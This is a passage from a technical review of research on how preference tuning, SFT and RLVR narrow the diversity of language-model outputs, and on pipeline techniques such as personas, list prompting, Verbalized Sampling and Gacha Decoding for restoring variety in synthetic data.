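Shypula and colleagues repeated the comparison with 100 creative writing prompts. No program can check a story, so they had GPT-4.1-mini rate the quality V of each story and the similarity of pairs of stories, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A pair's score is

V(first story) × V(second story) × (1 − similarity)

They report that preference-tuned models again had more effective diversity than SFT models. The scores themselves hardly bear this out. These are the averages over the three kinds of prompt for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and the Tülu 3 models built on it, in per cent:

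| | Quality | Difference between stories, ignoring quality | Effective diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 33 | 72 | 9.3 |
| SFT | 57 | 59 | 19.4 |
| DPO | 88 | 32 | 19.2 |
| RL | 89 | 28 | 18.8 |

SFT doubled effective diversity. Preference tuning then made the stories much better but also much more alike, which left effective diversity little changed. The 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 models follow the same pattern. Of the Tülu 2 models, only the 7-billion-parameter one gained noticeably from preference tuning. But in a smaller test on ten other story prompts, preference tuning did better than SFT, with an effect size of 0.62.

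The formula also counts quality twice, once for each story in the pair, so a moderate gain in quality can offset a large loss of variety. If it counted quality only once, the SFT model in the table would score about a third higher than the RL model. A publisher who can edit weak drafts would want a different formula from a company that prints the output unread.

Averaged over the prompts, all four of Meta's own chat models had lower effective diversity on stories than their base models, which contradicts the paper's general statement that every kind of post-training raises effective diversity. Several were also rated no higher in quality than their base models. That is odd for chat models, and the prompts may have suited them badly.

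Shypula and colleagues found that preference tuning made the wording of programs less varied but the wording of stories more varied, so even the direction of the effect depended on the task. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that the effect of alignment depends on which aspect of diversity researchers measure and how they sample.

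### What counted as valid and different

The programming result is the best evidence for this side, but its standard of validity is very low. A function that ignores its input and returns 7 is valid, and one that returns 8 counts as a different valid program. A developer making training data for a coding model would reject both because neither does anything interesting. A stricter standard would lower every model's score and could change the ranking, since nobody knows whether the base models' working programs were more or less interesting than the aligned models'.

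The comparison also took output type into account, so returning the number 5 and returning the text "5" counted as different behaviour. Shypula and colleagues largely addressed this in a further experiment, in which they accepted only lists of fewer than 1,000 integers and told the models so in the prompt. RL still beat SFT on effective diversity, with an effect size of 3.14, so differences in output type do not explain the result.

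The formula for comparing programs in pairs has a separate problem. Shypula and colleagues use the share of pairs that differ because the share of distinct outputs falls as a sample grows, which would make it unfair to compare ten valid programs from one model with thirty from another. As printed, however, the formula gives a distance of 0 when both programs are invalid or when both are valid and behave the same, and 1 in every other case. It therefore counts a valid program and an invalid one as different.

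This error would matter a good deal if someone applied the formula to unfiltered output. Suppose 20 of 100 programs are valid and all 20 do the same thing. The printed formula counts the 1,600 valid–invalid pairs, out of 4,950 possible pairs, as different, so it gives a diversity of 0.32 when the right answer is 0. An appendix states the rule correctly, with a distance of 0 if either program is invalid. The error should not affect the main results, because the code scores mostly use the simple count of distinct behaviours, and Shypula and colleagues used pairs mainly for the valid-only comparison.

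Even the corrected pairwise score is barely affected by rare outputs. A model that produces ten kinds of program equally often scores 0.90. If it also produced a thousand other kinds that together made up 1% of its output, the score would still round to 0.90. A pipeline that draws millions of samples would find many of those extra kinds, and finding them may be the reason for drawing so many samples.

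### How the ranking can reverse

Thirty-two samples is a small budget for a synthetic data pipeline. A model that goes from 20% to 95% valid output produces almost five times as many valid samples, but it can't improve much further. The loss from repetition keeps growing with the number of samples, because each new one is more likely to duplicate one the pipeline already has.

The invented example from the start of this section can be extended to larger samples. Suppose the aligned model can produce 45 kinds of valid output and the base model 90, and that each model produces its own kinds equally often. A model with M kinds is then expected to show M × [1 − (1 − 1/M)^v] of them in v valid outputs. This reproduces the figures of 18 and 40 for 100 samples. It also gives the expected number of distinct valid outputs at other budgets:

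| Samples drawn | Base model | Aligned model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 32 | 6 | 22 |
| 100 | 18 | 40 |
| 310 | 45 | 45 |
| 1,000 | 80 | 45 |

At 32 samples, the aligned model looks more than three times as good as the base model. But it levels off at 45 well before 1,000 samples, and by then the base model is far ahead, even though 800 of its samples were useless. Anyone who stopped the experiment at 32 or 100 samples would have chosen the wrong model for this pipeline.

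Real models do not produce a fixed number of kinds with equal probability. An aligned model may have many rare outputs and keep producing new ones slowly, and the crossover may come at a million samples or never. Shypula and colleagues leave open whether some classes of model run out of new programs sooner than others. Karouzos and colleagues cite similar crossovers in pass@k, where base models overtook RLVR-trained ones at large sample budgets. The example shows only that a model can lead at 32 samples and still fall far behind later.

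### When filtering costs more than sampling

The case for aligned models is strongest when each output takes a long time to check. If an expert needs five minutes per output, checking 100 samples from the aligned model in the example takes about eight hours and yields 40 distinct valid ones. Checking 1,000 samples from the base model takes 83 hours and yields 80. The aligned model is the better choice for someone who needs 30 or 40 good examples, but it cannot produce 70 with this prompt, however many samples are drawn.

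When a program can check each output with very little computation, the computation needed to generate outputs matters more. Shypula and colleagues found that small models, down to around 500 million parameters, often produced the most effective diversity per parameter. That measure favours small models almost automatically, because effective diversity cannot exceed 1 and a 500-million-parameter model needs only 1/140 of a 70-billion-parameter model's score to match it. Still, if invalid outputs waste only computing time, a small model that fails often can be a reasonable choice, and so can a base model.

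Filters also make mistakes, which favours aligned models even at large sampling budgets. Suppose the filter accepts every good output and 5% of the bad ones. Of the base model's 1,000 samples, 800 are bad, and 40 of those get through. Bad outputs rarely duplicate each other, so removing repeats leaves 80 kinds of good output and about 40 bad outputs, and a third of the final set is bad. The aligned model's final set has 45 kinds of good output and two or three bad outputs. A base model's extra variety is therefore most useful when the filter is nearly perfect, as with a proof checker or thorough tests, and much less useful when another language model judges the outputs.

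## The case that good pipeline design can supply the variety

The base model in the last section's example pulled ahead only because both models answered the same prompt a thousand times. Few engineers would build a training set that way. They can change the topic, imagined reader, format or model between calls, which varies the output even if each model always answers a given prompt the same way. People who think pipeline design can supply the variety accept that post-training narrows the range of answers to a prompt and even removes some good ones. They think this matters little because post-training also makes models better at following instructions, so a pipeline can get variety by specifying it.

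### Variety within prompts and between them

The argument rests on an identity from information theory. If X is the prompt and Y the answer, the entropy of all the output together is

H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y)

H(Y | X) is the average entropy of the answers to a single prompt. The mutual information, I(X; Y), measures how much the answers depend on the prompt. Raising e to the power of each side of H(Y) = H(Y | X) + I(X; Y) turns the sum into a product of two effective numbers, one for variety within prompts and one for variety between prompts. *Conditional Vendi Score* (2024) similarly splits the Vendi score into a part that comes from the model and a part that comes from the prompts.

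The table uses the fruit example, in which post-training cut the effective number of answers from 3.6 to 1.2, and assumes the model is just as narrow on every other prompt.

| Set-up | Within each prompt | Between prompts | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, one prompt sampled 10,000 times | 3.6 | 1 | 3.6 |
| Post-trained model, one prompt sampled 10,000 times | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Post-trained model, 10,000 prompts that lead to only 50 separate sets of answers | 1.2 | 50 | 60 |
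| Post-trained model, 10,000 prompts with no answers in common | 1.2 | 10,000 | 12,000 |

Taking one answer to each prompt in the last row gives 10,000 different answers, even if the model barely varies its answer to any one prompt. The third row is the exception, because prompts add variety only if they change the answers, and 10,000 rewordings of fifty requests add no more variety than fifty prompts. Varying the prompts also helps someone building a training set, who can always ask a different question, more than someone trying to prove one theorem, who can only suggest different approaches.

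### Why a higher temperature is a poor substitute

*Improving Diversity in Language Models* (Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues, 2025) explains why raising the temperature often disappoints, though it is an obvious thing to try because it requires no design work. The paper measures precision, the share of a model's output that is plausible under a reference distribution such as human text, and recall, the share of that distribution that the model covers. A pipeline that lacks variety needs higher recall.

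Raising the temperature shifts probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. At most points in a sentence only a small fraction of the vocabulary is acceptable, so most of that probability goes to unacceptable tokens and only a little to good tokens that were rarely sampled before. The chance of sampling at least one unacceptable token grows with the length of the answer. If unacceptable tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 100-token answer avoids them all 37% of the time, and a 500-token answer only 0.7% of the time.

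Verine and colleagues prove an upper bound on both precision and recall that gets tighter as acceptable text gets rarer. In a simplified case that they solve exactly, recall commonly rises with temperature at first, then falls below its value at a temperature of 1. They conclude that developers should train a model for coverage and then lower the temperature when they want precision, which is mostly the opposite of what preference tuning does.

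*Gacha Decoding* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested extreme temperatures on the open model GPT-OSS-120B. Its Vendi scores count only responses with at least 95% of the average quality of ordinary sampling. At a temperature of 3, with sampling limited to the 20 most likely tokens, the score rose from 2.41 to 3.46 for chat questions but fell from 5.25 to 0.44 for stories. The interfaces to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.5 didn't let pipelines change the temperature when the model reasoned before answering.

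Small increases in temperature can still help. Zhang and colleagues generated poems at temperatures between 0.4 and 1.4 and found that adjusting the temperature combined well with a better prompt.

### Choosing the variety before the model writes

A more dependable approach is to make the random choices in ordinary code. Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026), in *NeMo Data Designer*, describe NVIDIA's open-source tool for this, which they say has helped to generate about 10 trillion tokens. One of their pipelines produces examples for training models to turn plain requests into SQL database queries:

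1. Samplers draw an industry, a topic, an SQL concept, a difficulty level, a type of messy data and a writing style, from lists and proportions that the engineer sets.
2. A model writes a request to fit those values, then a database layout with some irrelevant tables, then the query. Each prompt includes what came before.
3. Programs check the syntax, and five model judges score the result.
4. The engineer inspects a small batch, adjusts the lists or prompts, and only then runs the pipeline in full.

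Twenty industries, thirty SQL concepts, five difficulty levels and six styles would give 18,000 combinations, and the model's tendencies don't affect which ones come up. Seed documents also provide variety, with less planning. The engineer puts a different web page, contract or code file in each prompt, and the variety of the human authors carries over into the questions.

Most of the work goes into candidates that are rejected. The SQL pipeline generated 300,000 candidates and kept 96,500. Each candidate needed three writing steps and five judges, so each example kept took about 25 model calls. Another pipeline, for training search agents, started from 50,000 paths through the Wikidata knowledge graph and ended with about 7,000 usable examples.

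Filtering can also undo the planned mix, as Greco and colleagues warn. Suppose 10% of the seeds specify a rare dialect, and 10% of the candidates generated from them pass the checks, compared with 40% of the rest. The dialect then makes up 2.7% of the finished dataset. Someone has to compare the accepted records with the plan and add what is missing.

Greco and colleagues report that accuracy on BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, rose from 26.8% to 41.8%. The extra SQL practice and the strict checking presumably account for much of the gain, so it is weak evidence that variety alone helps.

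### Do personas change more than the wording?

In persona prompting, the model writes as a described person or writes a question that person might ask. Sceptics suspect this changes little except tone.

*Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) tested two large models on 100 creative-writing prompts with no persona, a detailed persona or just a job title. In DeepSeek-V3, a score for the variety of word sequences rose from 3.15 without personas to 3.26 with detailed ones and 3.23 with job titles. Asking for shorter answers, with no persona, raised it to 3.32. In Llama-3.3-70B, personas slightly lowered the score. A measure of similarity in meaning barely changed in either model.

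This was a hard test for personas because the set without them already contained answers to 100 different prompts, which supplied most of the variety between prompts. The experiment shows that personas add little variety once the questions differ, but they seem to add much more when a single question is repeated. When Geng and colleagues drew up to 256 responses per chat question from Claude Opus 4.8, personas gave more variety than any other published method they tried, though less than a plain request for a list.

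Kambhatla and colleagues also found that instructions that models wrote from personas were less varied than those people wrote. An engineer with real user questions should probably start from those and use personas to expand on them.

### Asking for several answers at once

When a model answers the same prompt in fifty separate calls, no call has access to the other forty-nine answers. If the model writes a list instead, the earlier items are in its context and it can avoid repeating them, as the larger Tülu models did with random numbers.

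*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on real chat prompts, using 18 open models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. With 50 answers collected per question, a randomly chosen model gave 13.7 different answers when asked for one at a time and 27.8 when asked to list all possible answers. The average quality score fell from 4.9 to 3.7 with lists, and later items tended to be worse. On a second set of questions, the listed answers were about a third as long. Lists therefore suit names, topics and short questions much better than stories.

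The alternative for long outputs is to show the model its earlier answers and ask for a different one. This takes one call per answer, the calls can't run in parallel, and the model has to reread all its earlier answers each time. For 100 answers of 200 tokens each, it writes 20,000 tokens but rereads about 990,000, although storing intermediate results can reduce the computation needed for rereading.

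### Verbalized Sampling

Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling as a remedy for typicality bias. It asks the model to list several responses and give a probability for each. Their ready-made prompt requests five responses, sampled at random either from the full distribution or from its tails, where each response should have a probability below 0.10. Lowering that threshold makes the responses more unusual.

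They reason that a narrowed model gives the most typical reply to any request, so it tells one particular joke when asked for a joke. When it is asked for a distribution of jokes, the most typical reply is a spread of jokes, which may resemble what the base model learned. In support, they asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities. The probabilities it gave, averaged over ten trials, were close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, an open collection of pretraining text.

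They tested the method on ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1. For poems, stories and jokes, they took 100 prompts per task and 30 responses per prompt, five to a call. Diversity, measured by embedding distance, was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with direct prompting, and larger models gained more than smaller ones. The basic version lowered quality somewhat, but versions with a reasoning step or several turns avoided this in the larger models. People also rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

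| | Direct prompt | Plain list | Verbalized Sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Nearly all of the improvement for jokes came from asking for a list, but the probabilities seem to have added to the improvement for poems and stories.

After DPO, poems by the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model kept 66.8% of the base model's diversity with Verbalized Sampling, compared with 23.8% with direct prompting. So the model could still produce much of the variety that seemed lost. However, the base model's figure includes its bad poems, so matching it fully may not be a sensible target.

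The method also produced more of the correct answers to 40 questions such as "Name a US state", with almost no loss of accuracy. In simulated conversations about giving to charity, it brought the donations closer to those people actually made.

The experiment closest to a working pipeline used synthetic mathematics problems. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each wrote 1,000 competition problems with each prompting method, and Qwen3-32B solved them. Zhang and colleagues then trained three small Qwen models on each set and averaged their accuracy over three mathematics benchmarks.

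| Source of the training problems | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| No synthetic data | 32.8% |
| Direct prompt | 30.6% |
| Direct prompt with a reasoning step | 33.7% |
| Plain list | 34.3% |
| One problem per turn, each different | 33.2% |
| Verbalized Sampling | 36.1% |
| Verbalized Sampling with a reasoning step | 36.9% |
| Verbalized Sampling over several turns | 37.5% |

Training on problems from the direct prompt made the models worse, but rewording the prompt turned the loss into a gain. Both sides can use this result, because it shows that narrow output can do harm and that a better prompt can prevent it. The comparison doesn't include a list of mathematical topics or a set of seed problems, which an experienced engineer would have tried first.

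### What later tests found

Later comparisons have found less benefit from asking for probabilities. Liu and colleagues left Verbalized Sampling out of their main experiments because it did no better than their plain request to list all answers. On open-ended questions, GPT-4o reached 11.0% of the best possible score after 50 answers with the plain request, and 8.7% when the request also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B reached 10.0% and 9.2%. On simple factual questions, adding probabilities helped Llama slightly and hurt GPT-4o.

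Geng and colleagues, who used newer models, also found that a plain list often beat Verbalized Sampling. They suspect their results differ from those of Zhang and colleagues because they tuned the length of the lists and collected up to 512 responses per prompt instead of a few dozen. Most of the added variety probably comes from asking for several answers together. Asking for probabilities as well may help when the lists are short, and it is easy to try.

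Engineers also combine Verbalized Sampling with other techniques. *Lost in the Request* (2026), a benchmark of email assistants, needed reworded requests, but generating them one per call kept producing the same stock opening. The researchers instead asked for six candidates per call, each with a different assigned framing, and kept the valid candidate whose opening words they had used least. They call this Verbalized Sampling, although the assigned framings and the selection for less-used openings probably contributed at least as much as asking for several candidates at once.

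### Stated probabilities and real ones

Another objection is that the stated probabilities may be wrong. According to earlier research cited in *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), models asked for their confidence in an answer mostly give figures between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. A pipeline that keeps all five responses can ignore the probabilities, so errors in them hardly affect variety. The errors matter when the proportions have to be right, as in simulated survey data.

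Even there, stated distributions often do better than repeated sampling. *CogGym* (2026), which compares people's judgements with those of models, tested both methods on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On text tasks, the median divergence from the human answers was 0.11 for the stated distribution and 0.29 for ten separate runs. Ten runs give a rough estimate of any distribution, so part of the gap is noise. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found the same tendency across nine tasks, but models built to imitate human behaviour did better when sampled.

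In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that, for most of the kinds of distribution they tested, a small Qwen model could state the distribution correctly but not sample from it. When they told it to flip a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Larger models did no better, and the best fix that required no training removed only 19% of the error. The practical solution is to have the model write the distribution and a random number generator sample from it.

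### Rolling the dice outside the model

Geng and colleagues' method, Gacha Decoding, uses this division of labour. The model first lists the decisions that will shape a response, such as a story's setting and narrator, without making any of them. For each decision in turn, it lists options that fit the choices so far, and a random number generator picks one. The model then drafts several complete plans, the generator picks one, and the model writes the response from it.

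With 256 responses per chat question from Claude Opus 4.8, the quality-gated Vendi score was 7.1 times as high as with direct sampling. When the model picked from its own lists instead, the score at 128 responses fell from 10.6 to 5.3 because the model kept choosing options near the middle.

Their most useful evidence for the optimists comes from five Qwen 3.5 models of different sizes. On chat and image prompts, the models that followed instructions better gave less varied answers under direct sampling but more varied ones under Gacha Decoding. If that holds generally, better post-training could increase the variety available to a well-designed pipeline while making the answers to any single prompt less varied.

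About 55 Gacha responses covered as much as 256 responses from lists, but producing them can take more computation. In a hypothetical case with five decisions per Gacha response and eight responses per list, each Gacha response would take eight steps of model work, or 440 steps for all 55, while the lists would supply 256 responses in 32 calls. Gacha is therefore most useful when each response takes a lot of work to check.

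### Using more than one model

Different models tend to give different answers, so mixing them should increase variety. Liu and colleagues found that no single model was best on most questions. The best model overall reached 23.8% of the maximum score for distinct, good answers. Choosing the best model for each question with hindsight would have reached 33.0%, but the selector they trained to predict the best model reached only 26.3%, or 26.7% when it split the work between two models. Adding a third or fourth model brought no further benefit. Generation also took two to three times as long, because the selector often chose larger models. Geng and colleagues cite research in which different model families gave similar answers to open-ended prompts, which limits what mixing can achieve.

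A base model and its aligned version can also generate a single answer together. *Optimizing Diversity and Quality through Base-Aligned Model Collaboration* (November 2025) describes one such method, BACo, in which a simple rule chooses which model generates each token. One version of the rule uses the base model when no next token is very likely, since several continuations are then plausible, but uses the aligned model for function words such as "and" to keep the text coherent. Changing the probability threshold adjusts the trade-off between quality and variety.

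On instructions, dialogue and stories, BACo's best rule scored 21.3% higher than the strongest rival method on a joint measure of diversity and quality. The experiments used pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. BACo requires running both models in a pair, and most developers of closed models do not offer access to the base model.

### Who writes the list of topics?

The hardest objection to answer is that if an aligned model writes the topics, personas or options, its blind spots move from the answers to the plan. Ten options for each of five decisions give 100,000 different plans, but if the model never lists a narrator over seventy, none of the stories has one.

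Working step by step helps somewhat, because each choice suggests new options. In Geng and colleagues' tests on chat, asking for one decision at a time scored 10.6, while asking for complete plans in one list scored 7.6. Only the step-by-step method produced second-person versions of a horror story set in a Singapore apartment. *Persona Generators* (2026) instead uses a model to improve persona-writing code over many rounds, rewarding code whose personas span the full range of traits and opinions. The resulting personas covered more of that range than the alternatives and matched real human traits better than personas from methods designed to copy population statistics.

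NVIDIA built its Nemotron-Personas collection by drawing age, education, occupation and location from a statistical model of census tables and using a language model only to write the descriptions. Greco and colleagues report that when a language model generated the whole persona, it failed to reproduce even the age distribution of the United States. Census tables can correct this because someone has already counted the population. No such count exists for kinds of bug, research ideas or ways to attack a model, so a pipeline for these can vary only the features that a person or a model has listed.

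## Where the narrowing comes from and how much of it removes good answers

Prompting can bring back only answers that a model can still produce, so it matters which training stage narrows the output and whether good answers disappear along with bad ones. Experiments on open models do not fully support either of two views on these questions. According to the theory of KL-penalised training, preference tuning and reinforcement learning cause the narrowing. Some researchers think most of the lost variety was bad output, and they expect much of the loss to disappear once they exclude wrong answers.

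### Where Olmo 3 lost its variety

Karouzos and colleagues compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, all with 7 billion parameters. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from mathematics and code to summaries, stories and contested opinions. They measured diversity in four ways: a length-corrected count of word sequences, mean embedding distance, the Vendi score, and a classifier that detects whether two answers imply or contradict each other. For models that reason before answering, they measured only the final answers.

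The versions belong to three lines of training:

- Think models reason at length before they answer. Their SFT data held about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two teacher models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- Instruct models answer directly. Their SFT started from the Think model as it stood after its own SFT, and added about 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources.
- RL-Zero models went straight from the base model to RLVR.

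The table shows how much of the base model's mean embedding distance remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tasks.

| | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | no SFT | no DPO | 93% |

Think lost 62% of the base model's variety at SFT and almost nothing afterwards. Instruct lost 38% at SFT and another 23 percentage points at DPO. Both ended with a little over a third of the original variety. By the Vendi score, 16 answers from the base model were as varied as about 3.4 completely different answers, and 16 from the finished models were as varied as about 1.8.

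Most of the narrowing in Think therefore came before the stages that the theory of KL-penalised training covers. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between the lines to the data used to train them, and suspect that two teachers supplied too narrow a range of answers. The Instruct line gives this some support, because its SFT began from the already narrow Think model and raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base level. SFT can therefore restore variety as well as remove it. But the two datasets also differ in subject and format, and no run changed only the number of teachers.

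The same stage could also have opposite effects on different tasks. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, DPO raised Instruct's variety by 21% of the base level, and RLVR then removed 37%.

Most of the RL-Zero models had learned little, which makes their 93% less encouraging. They answered between 50% and 61% of GSM8K problems correctly at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. But one RL-Zero model, which trained for longer on code, raised its first-attempt success on the programming benchmark HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and its correct programs were slightly more alike than Instruct's. This is one model on one task, but it suggests that RLVR without SFT also narrows good output when it improves the model.

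All of these figures come from one model family at one size, with a temperature of 0.6. When Karouzos and colleagues gave the base model its recommended settings, its mean embedding distance rose only from 0.32 to 0.37, so temperature does not explain the fall. They did not repeat this check on the finished models. The measures also sometimes give different results. On stories, embedding distance fell sharply, but the classifier's diversity score fell only from 1.16 in the base model to 1.12 in Think.

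### Does reasoning before the answer cause it?

A model that reasons at length might give the same answer each time because its reasoning leads to that answer. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues made the Think models skip their reasoning by starting each response with an empty reasoning block. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and by 32 on HumanEval. They report that variety did not recover on any task and conclude that the narrowing is in the model's weights.

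The paper's own results contradict this conclusion for summaries. When the finished Think model ran without reasoning, its mean embedding distance doubled on Reddit posts, from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The distance more than doubled on one set of news articles and nearly doubled on another. But the summaries also got much worse. On the Reddit posts, a model judge preferred them to the reference summaries 12.5% of the time, down from 38%, so the extra variety may consist largely of poor summaries. On the other twelve tasks, the average distance was 0.118 both with and without reasoning, so the conclusion holds for most of the paper's tasks.

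### Errors removed and correct answers lost

Karouzos and colleagues measured variety on six tasks that a program can grade, both among all 16 answers and among only the correct ones. If post-training had only removed errors, variety among the correct answers would not have changed. The table shows the mean embedding distances for the base model and the finished Instruct model. The fourth column is the fall among correct answers divided by the fall among all answers, and the last is the share that they report as real narrowing.

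| Task | All answers | Correct answers only | Ratio of the two falls | Reported share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IFEval (instructions about format) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% | 83% |
| MATH, algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| MATH, geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
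| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% | under 10% |

The reported shares are close to the simple ratios except on MBPP, where the structure of the programs also suggests real narrowing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average structural difference between correct programs fell from 0.93 in the base model to 0.69 in Instruct and 0.59 in Think.

The two extreme results are the least reliable. IFEval checks only whether an answer follows an instruction about its form, such as a length limit, so a useless answer of the right length counts as correct. Some of the 83% may be bad text that happened to fit the format. On HumanEval, the base model solved 14% of the problems in 16 attempts, so the figure for its correct programs is based on only about 23 of the 164 problems. The paper also gives the base model's average accuracy as 1.6% in one place and 18% in another.

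In the mathematics results, which are sounder, well over half of the narrowing was among correct solutions. The absolute loss was small, though, because those solutions varied little to begin with, at least in the final text. The base model's correct solutions to a GSM8K problem had a Vendi score of only 1.7, and the finished models' scores on most of the six tasks were between 1.3 and 1.6. Two solutions that use different methods can also get similar embeddings because they discuss the same numbers, so the measure may miss some of the variety that matters for hard problems.

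A more direct test of lost answers is whether the model can still solve the same problems in 16 attempts. On GSM8K, all the models solved between 94% and 97%. On the geometry problems, the finished models solved more (63% for Instruct and 60% for Think) than the base model (50%). On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the share of questions with at least one correct answer fell from 28.5% in the base model to about 19% in both finished models. At this sample size, post-training caused no loss on these mathematics problems but removed some correct answers to factual questions.

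### What the voting results show

Taking a majority vote over 16 answers raised the base model's GSM8K accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised Think's only from 93.0% to 93.4%. Karouzos and colleagues see Think's smaller gain as a drawback of narrowing, but Think could have improved by at most seven points, and its single answers were far more accurate than the base model's vote.

Their comparison of models with equal accuracy is fairer. On the algebra problems, the mathematics version of RL-Zero and the Think model without reasoning both got about 49% right at the first attempt. Voting raised accuracy by 15 percentage points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think. RL-Zero's correct solutions were also about twice as varied as Think's, and Karouzos and colleagues conclude that variety among correct solutions determines how much repeated sampling helps.

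A vote counts only final answers, so that explanation can't be quite right for voting. Two correct solutions by different methods add the same two votes as two copies of one solution. Voting works better when the wrong answers differ from one another. If a model is right 40% of the time, the correct answer will usually win the vote if the errors are spread over ten different numbers, but will lose if they are all the same number. Narrowing can therefore hurt a vote by making a model's mistakes more consistent. On TruthfulQA, where the most common answer is often the misconception, voting lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 8.6% for the base model and from 8.6% to 6.9% for Think.

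### Favourites that the base model already has

Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue in *Is Convergence Inevitable?* that models learn the answers they give most often in pretraining, and that SFT only reveals and amplifies them. They took 100 open-ended requests that earlier work had found to produce similar answers, and sampled 50 answers to each from the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 models. The answers were already very similar after SFT, with an average embedding similarity between 0.71 and 0.81. After DPO and RLVR, it was between 0.81 and 0.84.

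They call the later change modest, but DPO cut the remaining distance between answers by about a third for the Tülu 3 models. This first test also left out the base models, so it cannot show how much SFT contributed.

Fortier and colleagues ran controlled training experiments with simple metaphors such as "Time is a river." They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on 950 ordinary instruction examples plus 30 metaphors. The 30 metaphors demonstrated the format but included none of the test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) and none of the images the researchers expected the model to use for them. They then sampled 100 metaphors per topic. On average, the most common image for a topic appeared in 39% of its metaphors. These images were a river for time, a photograph for nostalgia, a shadow for doubt, a map for language and a compass for hope. The 30 examples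 cannot have taught the model these images, so the preferences almost certainly came from pretraining.

In separate runs, they added one more metaphor for each topic and changed only how popular its image already was:

| Image in the added metaphor | Share of later metaphors that used it |
| --- | --- |
| Most popular image for the topic | 48–92% |
| Sixth most popular | 1–12% |
| A food, as in "Time is a sandwich" | did not take hold |

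The model saw each added metaphor about 14 times, once per pass through the training set, but still did not use the sandwich metaphor. When the test was repeated with full fine-tuning, instead of training only a small set of added weights, the food images appeared in 0% of samples.

SFT can introduce convergence as well as amplify it, although Fortier and colleagues conclude that it can only amplify it. In a further experiment on time, the model learned the sandwich metaphor once the training set held five to seven copies of it, less than 1% of the examples. A real SFT dataset could easily repeat a stock phrase that often. The one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues also made the model favour new answers, even where it had initially favoured the opposite.

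The tests on base models are stronger evidence. Fortier and colleagues gave three base models the start of a metaphor to complete. With a plain introduction, the answers varied widely. When the introduction was "Sure! Happy to help", as in an assistant's reply, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river in 87% of samples. Olmo 3 and Qwen3 most often compared it to a thief, in 85% and 76% of samples. Answers on other topics narrowed less, and Qwen3's most common image for nostalgia, a ghost, appeared in only 16%.

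The effect also depended on the examples in the prompt. After three well-known metaphors, Llama 3.1 compared time to a river or a thief in 99% of samples. After three less conventional ones, it chose something else in 71% of samples, using 26 different images. The base model can therefore produce narrow or varied output, depending on the kind of text the prompt resembles. SFT may work partly by making every prompt resemble a request to an assistant.

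Some of this convergence could still come indirectly from aligned models. Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge than the other two, and Fortier and colleagues suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more assistant-style text.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

Karouzos and colleagues measure how much the spread of answers shrinks, while Fortier and colleagues mostly examine which answer is most common. Both can be right, as in the fruit example from the background section, where pretraining made "apple" the most common answer and post-training removed most of the spread.

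Pretraining does not always determine the final favourite, either. With the assistant-style prompt, the Llama 3.1 base model's favourites were a time machine for nostalgia, a bridge for language and a light for hope. After SFT on the 30 unrelated metaphors, they were a photograph, a map and a compass. Only the river and the shadow remained favourites. Fortier and colleagues suggest that base models have several competing favourites, and that different prompts or training data expose different ones.

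The prompting result also affects how to interpret the 62% loss in Olmo 3. A base model given a bare question sometimes writes something other than an answer, and that text counts towards its measured diversity. Part of the loss therefore comes from losing these non-answers, which does not harm a pipeline. Nobody knows how large that part is, because measuring it would require a base model that was already writing in the role of an assistant.

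The two papers disagree about the remedy. Karouzos and colleagues advise developers to draw SFT data from more teachers, whereas Fortier and colleagues doubt that more varied SFT data would help directly. The evidence slightly favours Karouzos and colleagues, because the metaphor experiments changed only a handful of examples in a small dataset, while the Instruct line replaced millions of them and regained variety. But Instruct ended up as narrow as Think after DPO and RLVR, so better SFT data may not be enough.

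Models can sometimes recover answers they have stopped giving. After the one-sided training by Dierking and colleagues, Llama 3.1 had a short round of further training in which it only had to say which answer matched which view. Its success at switching sides in multiple-choice questions rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default answers hardly changed. The further training used questions worded much like the test questions, which may have helped, but the speed of the recovery suggests that the first round had mostly suppressed the other view rather than erased it.

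### The TruthfulQA comparison

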